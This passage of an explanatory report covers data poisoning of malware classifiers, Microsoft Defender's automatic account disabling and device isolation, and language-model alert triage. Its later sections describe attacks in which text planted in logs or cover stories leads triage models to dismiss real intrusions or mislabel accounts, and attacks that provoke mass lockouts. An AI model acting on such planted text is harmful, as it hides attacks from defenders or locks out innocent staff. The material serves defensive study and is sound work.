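That partial protection also took a lot of work, since the 500 files made up 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android ones. A drift detector can even help the attacker, because a developer who retrains on the most unusual files may be choosing the poisoned ones.

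### Checking labels before and after training

Recording where each file came from lets a developer give public uploads less weight than files from trusted sources. Yang, Wang and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of near-identical files, since their attack relies on many copies of each target. A limit would make the attack harder but would not prevent it, since five copies per target still worked more than half the time. Excluding public uploads would be safer, but the detector would then learn about new malware later.

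Delaying the labels gives antivirus companies time to correct accidental errors. Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 files for over a year and found that more than half of all changes in an engine's verdict reversed the next day. Longer waits helped less: only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdicts from all 65 engines from the first day onwards, and the share was the same when measured from day 50 onwards. Counting how many engines flag a file smooths out many of these changes, but an engine may go on flagging a deliberately planted fragment indefinitely. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan files on its own, according to *Maat* (2020), so a developer who waits may get the old verdict again.

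Disagreement between antivirus engines is a useful warning sign. Only about a fifth of the engines flagged the altered Android apps, so a rule that sent apps to an analyst when the engines disagreed would have caught many of them. The rule would also send the analyst a lot of new malware that most engines could not yet detect.

Automatic filters that look for odd training examples have done poorly. Lan and colleagues tried one that compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours, but the poisoned copies were one another's neighbours and all had the same wrong label. With 100 copies of TikTok at the 1% false-positive setting, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of repeats. In the Windows study, six defences each reduced the average success rate from 92% to between 82% and 87%. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Since poison made up 3.7% of the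 training set, a filter that ranked the files well could have removed nearly all of it.

Utomo and colleagues found that a filter's success depends on how conspicuous the poisoned training samples are. In one test with correctly labelled poisoned samples, a filter caught all the samples from an obvious attack that succeeded 98% of the time, but only 6% of those from a subtler attack that succeeded 94% of the time.

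Trusted samples held out of training can reveal errors that the other checks miss, but their labels must not come from the antivirus engines. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) points out that if a test set contains the same wrong labels as the training set, even a perfectly corrected model will score lower than it should. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from experts' technical reports. Labeling this carefully is slow, and Zhu and colleagues' verified set had only 356 files.

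Average accuracy on trusted files would still not reveal an attack on one program. In a set of 10,000 files, misclassifying the one target lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A developer should therefore also keep a list of important programs and well-known malware, and investigate any of their verdicts that change after retraining. That check would have caught the attacks on TikTok and WannaCry before release. It cannot cover malware that analysts have not yet identified, so it is better at preventing false alarms than at finding hidden malware.

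## Microsoft Defender: disabling accounts and isolating devices automatically

A false alarm from an antivirus engine usually stops someone from using a program. Microsoft Defender can also respond to a detection by disabling an employee's account or disconnecting a computer from the network, without waiting for human approval. Microsoft introduced this feature, called automatic attack disruption, in November 2022, largely to stop ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

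### From signals to containment

According to Microsoft's documentation, attack disruption has three stages. Defender first correlates signals from devices, user accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread the attack. Finally, it contains them.

Correlating signals helps because each one can have an innocent explanation. Suppose an employee opens an unusual attachment, the laptop runs a command that few office workers use, and the employee's account then tries to log in to 20 servers. An administrator might do any one of these on a normal day, but all three within ten minutes look like an attack. Defender correlates signals using several kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees, small language models and graph models, which follow the links between accounts and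 devices.

The table lists the main responses, roughly from narrow to severe. A protected device is one that runs Defender.

| Action | What Defender blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Limited containment of a critical server | The network functions the attacker is using | The server's essential functions |
| Contain an IP address | Traffic between protected devices and a suspicious address | Other traffic |
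| Contain a user | The account's access to protected devices | The account elsewhere |
| Contain a device | Traffic between that device and protected devices | The device's other connections |
| Isolate a device | Nearly all the device's traffic | Its link to security services |
| Disable a user | The whole account | Nothing that needs the account |

The first action is for machines such as domain controllers, which check logins for a whole network. Fully isolating such a machine could disrupt the business, so Defender blocks only the functions that the attacker is misusing (Sharon, 2025, *Automatic attack disruption*).

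Microsoft added automatic device isolation as a preview in May 2026. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* contrasts isolation, which works on the suspect device itself, with containment, in which other protected devices block traffic to and from it. Containment therefore does little for a laptop in a café. Automatic isolation covers only employees' workstations, not servers.

In a case study, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first alert. Correlating the alerts and choosing a response took 102 of those seconds. The attack may have started well before the first alert at 09:23, since, according to the main timeline, the user opened the malicious file at some point between 08:30 and 09:22.

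### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft's documentation gives a confidence level of "99% or higher" for containment actions and defines confidence as the detectors' precision. If the figure applies equally to every action, 1,000 of every 100,000 automatic actions would be wrong at 99% precision.

Precision leaves out the attacks that a detector misses. A detector that acts on 99 attacks and one harmless event has 99% precision even if it misses 10,000 other attacks.

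The figure may also be too high for some customers, because precision depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose that, across all customers, Defender acts on 99 real attacks for every false alarm. A company with the usual amount of odd but harmless activity but only a tenth of the usual number of attacks would get about ten correct actions for every wrong one, a precision of 91%.

Microsoft sorts the detections into true and false positives using machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and expert review. If the same misleading evidence causes errors in both the detector and this check, Microsoft counts a false positive as a true positive. Expert review should catch some of these errors, but the published figure does not show how many.

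The harm from the 1,000 wrong actions depends mostly on whose account or device Defender cuts off. If 999 of them each stop one person from working for two hours, the total loss is about 2,000 working hours. If the last one disables an account that a hospital's booking system needs, and 5,000 people cannot work for two hours, that mistake adds 10,000 hours. Errors can also happen in groups, because Defender acts on whole incidents. One misjudged incident could disable 20 accounts in the same company, which is harder to cope with than losing one account in each of 20 companies.

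Microsoft reported in October 2023 that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts. The figure comes from internal data, with no comparison to similar attacks on organisations without the feature. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has published no overall false-positive rate.

### Lockouts on record

Published examples of attack disruption cutting off the wrong account are hard to find. In a reply on Microsoft's user forum, *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, Dylan reported never having seen it trigger on "frivolous detections". This lack of reported errors fits Microsoft's figure but is weak evidence for it, because few organisations publicise their lockouts.

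A different Microsoft system, the login service Entra ID, did lock out the wrong people in April 2025. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts at several organisations after Entra ID flagged passwords as leaked. According to the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' tokens, the temporary credentials that keep people signed in. When Microsoft invalidated the tokens, it triggered false leak alerts, which led to the lockouts. This failure did not require a classifier to misjudge anyone's behaviour.

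Microsoft dated the lockouts to a five-hour period on April 20 and said they affected a small percentage of users. But Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator's first-hand report, describes a lockout on a Saturday morning, and April 20 was a Sunday, so the problem may have started earlier than Microsoft said. The administrator suspected a false positive but recommended changing the password anyway, which takes little effort for one account and resolves the doubt.

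Even a correct response can cause trouble if staff don't recognise it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper from the security training organisation SANS Institute, describes a real incident from spring 2025. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on multiple devices. Analysts mistook these restrictions for the attack spreading and escalated the case to security leadership.

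According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Defender labels its own actions with a tag on the incident and a notice below the incident's title. But an analyst who first sees a wave of failed logins in another tool may not know to check the incident in Defender.

### Provoking the response

An attacker can try to avoid detection, as in the Cylance bypass, or trigger the response on purpose so that the defender locks out its own staff. Enriquez tested the second approach on a small network with 18 users, imitating a human intruder across several accounts until Defender's confidence was high enough for it to act. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, in Active Directory, which manages the network's accounts. The domain became inaccessible.

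High precision does not protect against this attack. The intruder's activity was malicious, so all 18 actions could count as correct detections.

The same activity would do less damage in a large company. If it disabled 18 of 10,000 accounts, 99.8% would still work, but losing the administrator's account matters in a company of any size. The attacker would presumably need access to the network first, and someone who can already act as a domain administrator can do worse things than get that account disabled. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, suggested the more plausible motive of disrupting administrators' accounts to delay their response to the main attack.

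Microsoft did not comment on the paper. It told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on and exclude particular users, devices or addresses where necessary, because even minutes of extra access can cause significant harm.

### Forced false alarms and lost trust

Attackers can also use false alarms to make people distrust a detector. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested this on pairs of text models. One model classified a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review, and the other warned if somebody had altered the text to fool the first. The attack added words that triggered the warning but left the first model's answer correct, so the warning would look pointless to a human moderator.

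Across four collections of texts, the average accuracy of the warning models fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection. A simple check on the first model's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy. The results show that an attacker can produce many false alarms without making the main classifier fail. However, the texts were reviews and news stories rather than security alerts, and the accuracy figures do not measure how quickly people stop believing the warnings.

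Security teams usually add exclusions to a noisy detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, were real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Each exclusion may make sense, but together they narrow what the rules can detect.

Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. The study found that an attacker could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file's location or name with no effort, for example when a rule ignores any file with a certain name. Another 33% required the attacker to gain special privileges first. An attacker who can make a rule produce enough false alarms might therefore get defenders to add an exclusion that later hides the real attack, though neither study tested that whole sequence.

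### Language models that triage alerts

Companies are turning to language models to triage alerts, or decide which ones deserve an analyst's attention. Microsoft reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated for lack of capacity. Some products also act on what they find. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, generally available since July, that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own. In September, Lefferts's *Reimagining the SOC for the agentic era in Microsoft Defender* (2026) announced a new foundation for Defender "built for agentic security".

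Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested alert triage in a simulated network modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the team would otherwise do. Suppose it receives 1,000 false alarms and ten attacks. The model leaves 100 false alarms and about six attacks, which the team can probably investigate in full. Without the model, a team that had time for only 58% of the alerts and picked them at random would also find about six attacks, but with far more work. A good team would probably do better because it investigates the most serious alerts first. In Canale's tests, attackers could also make the model close more of the real attacks by putting cover stories in text they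 controlled.

Canale then restricted the model with fixed rules. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4, the complete system kept 61% of the attacks, with 5.8 false positives a day. The rules sent 80% of the detected attacks straight to analysts, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it.

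That is encouraging, but with zero out of 25, the true rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The model did close four attacks in three new simulated networks. The system also detected only 17% of attacks of types left out of its tuning. Fixed rules can stop the model from discarding a serious alert, but they cannot detect an attack that produced no alert.

Attackers can mislead a language model that reads security logs because they write part of the logs, such as the username in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, hid misleading text in simulated logs of attacks. The text succeeded an average of 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest of three simple defences. Summaries were the most vulnerable output. A summary can leave out an attack without containing a false label, so a program that checks only labels would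 miss the error.

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model that could not take any action, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents. Canale's results with cover stories suggest that newer models still have the weakness. Both studies concerned text that makes an attack look harmless. If an agent can disable accounts, text that makes an innocent account look compromised could be just as dangerous, because it might cause a lockout even though no one has broken into that account.

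### Limiting the damage

Agreement between signals is weaker evidence when they share a source, as with antivirus products that run the same engine. At QNET, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, but both concerned activity on one computer. The verdict was right, though an unusual script run by an administrator could mislead both engines at once. A suspicious email and an unexpected login from another country would be better confirmation, since one innocent event is less likely to explain both.

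Waiting for more evidence can also mean acting too late. In one attack, Microsoft found that the attacker's first malicious action with a stolen account had already exposed the organisation's Active Directory credentials. The company has since developed predictive shielding, which applies restrictions where an attack is predicted to go next. This gains time but relies on weaker evidence, because the people it restricts may not have done anything suspicious yet.

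Staff can undo these actions by releasing a device or re-enabling an account from Defender's portal, and isolation ends by itself after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. But staff need a working account to do this, and Dylan recommended an emergency procedure in case a bug or a security test locks out an important user. Isolation can also make itself harder to undo. trackr.live quotes a Microsoft warning that a device which sends all its traffic through a virtual private network cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated.

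Containment can also end too soon. Microsoft's configuration guide warns about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has an active account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled, while the attacker still had the password.

Customers can exclude users, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, since an attacker who takes over an excluded account can keep using it. The accounts that would cause the most harm if disabled by mistake are often also the most useful to an intruder. For critical servers, limited containment is a better compromise where it is available, because it restricts the server without shutting it down.

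According to the configuration guide, Defender's attack disruption can contain a device without human approval even if its device group has a "semi" level of automation, including the level described as requiring approval for all folders. Administrators could easily misread these settings as requiring approval for containment. To prevent containment without approval, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also switches off other automatic investigation and repair for the group.

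A cap on the number of automatic actions would limit provoked lockouts. *The Speed Problem*, a blog post by the technology reseller WWT, describes a design that contains threats automatically but must hand over to a person once it passes a threshold. A cap of five accounts would have left 13 of the 18 in Enriquez's test working. But if a real intruder controlled 40 accounts, the same cap would leave 35 of them usable until somebody responded.

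A simple cap also treats all accounts alike, so the administrator's account could still be among the first five. Enriquez calls for safeguards that consider each account's privileges. One such rule could require approval before Defender disables the last working administrator account. The rule would apply however confident the detector was, so misleading the detector would not defeat it.

### The cost of waiting for approval

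An approval step can only block or delay actions, so under normal conditions it cannot make wrong containments more common. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for checks of this kind. However, the step also blocks or delays correct actions.

How much the delay matters depends on the attacker's speed. SANS cites 2023 data in which intruders took 79 minutes on average to start moving from the first computer to others, and about seven minutes in the fastest case. An analyst who approves an action within ten minutes would be in time for the average intruder but not the fastest. In one test, an automated attack tool gained full privileges in about 60 seconds, less than half the time Defender took to isolate the computer at QNET. Even automatic containment may come too late to protect the first computer from such a tool,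 though it can still slow the spread to others.

In a ransomware case that Microsoft (2026) described, Defender acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to log in or gain access. The attack slowed significantly but continued, with another phase on the fifth day.

A rough calculation shows when waiting for approval is worthwhile. At 99% precision, Defender acts correctly 99 times for every mistake. If waiting ten minutes adds 20 working hours of damage to each real attack, and the approver never makes a mistake, then waiting adds 99 × 20 = 1,980 hours of damage for every wrong action it prevents. That is far more than the two hours lost when one person is locked out, but less than the 10,000 hours lost in the hospital lockout, so waiting would be worthwhile only to prevent the hospital lockout.

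The comparison changes again if an attacker could do more harm with the hospital's account than with an ordinary one. If each ten-minute delay there led to a loss of 200 hours instead of 20, waiting would lose 19,800 hours per mistake avoided, and automatic action would be the better choice. At 91% precision, with about ten correct actions per mistake, waiting would lose only about 2,000 hours and would be better. To set its approval rules, an organisation therefore needs to know both how important an account is and how often Defender is right about accounts of that kind on its own network, and it can't get that rate from Microsoft's overall figure.
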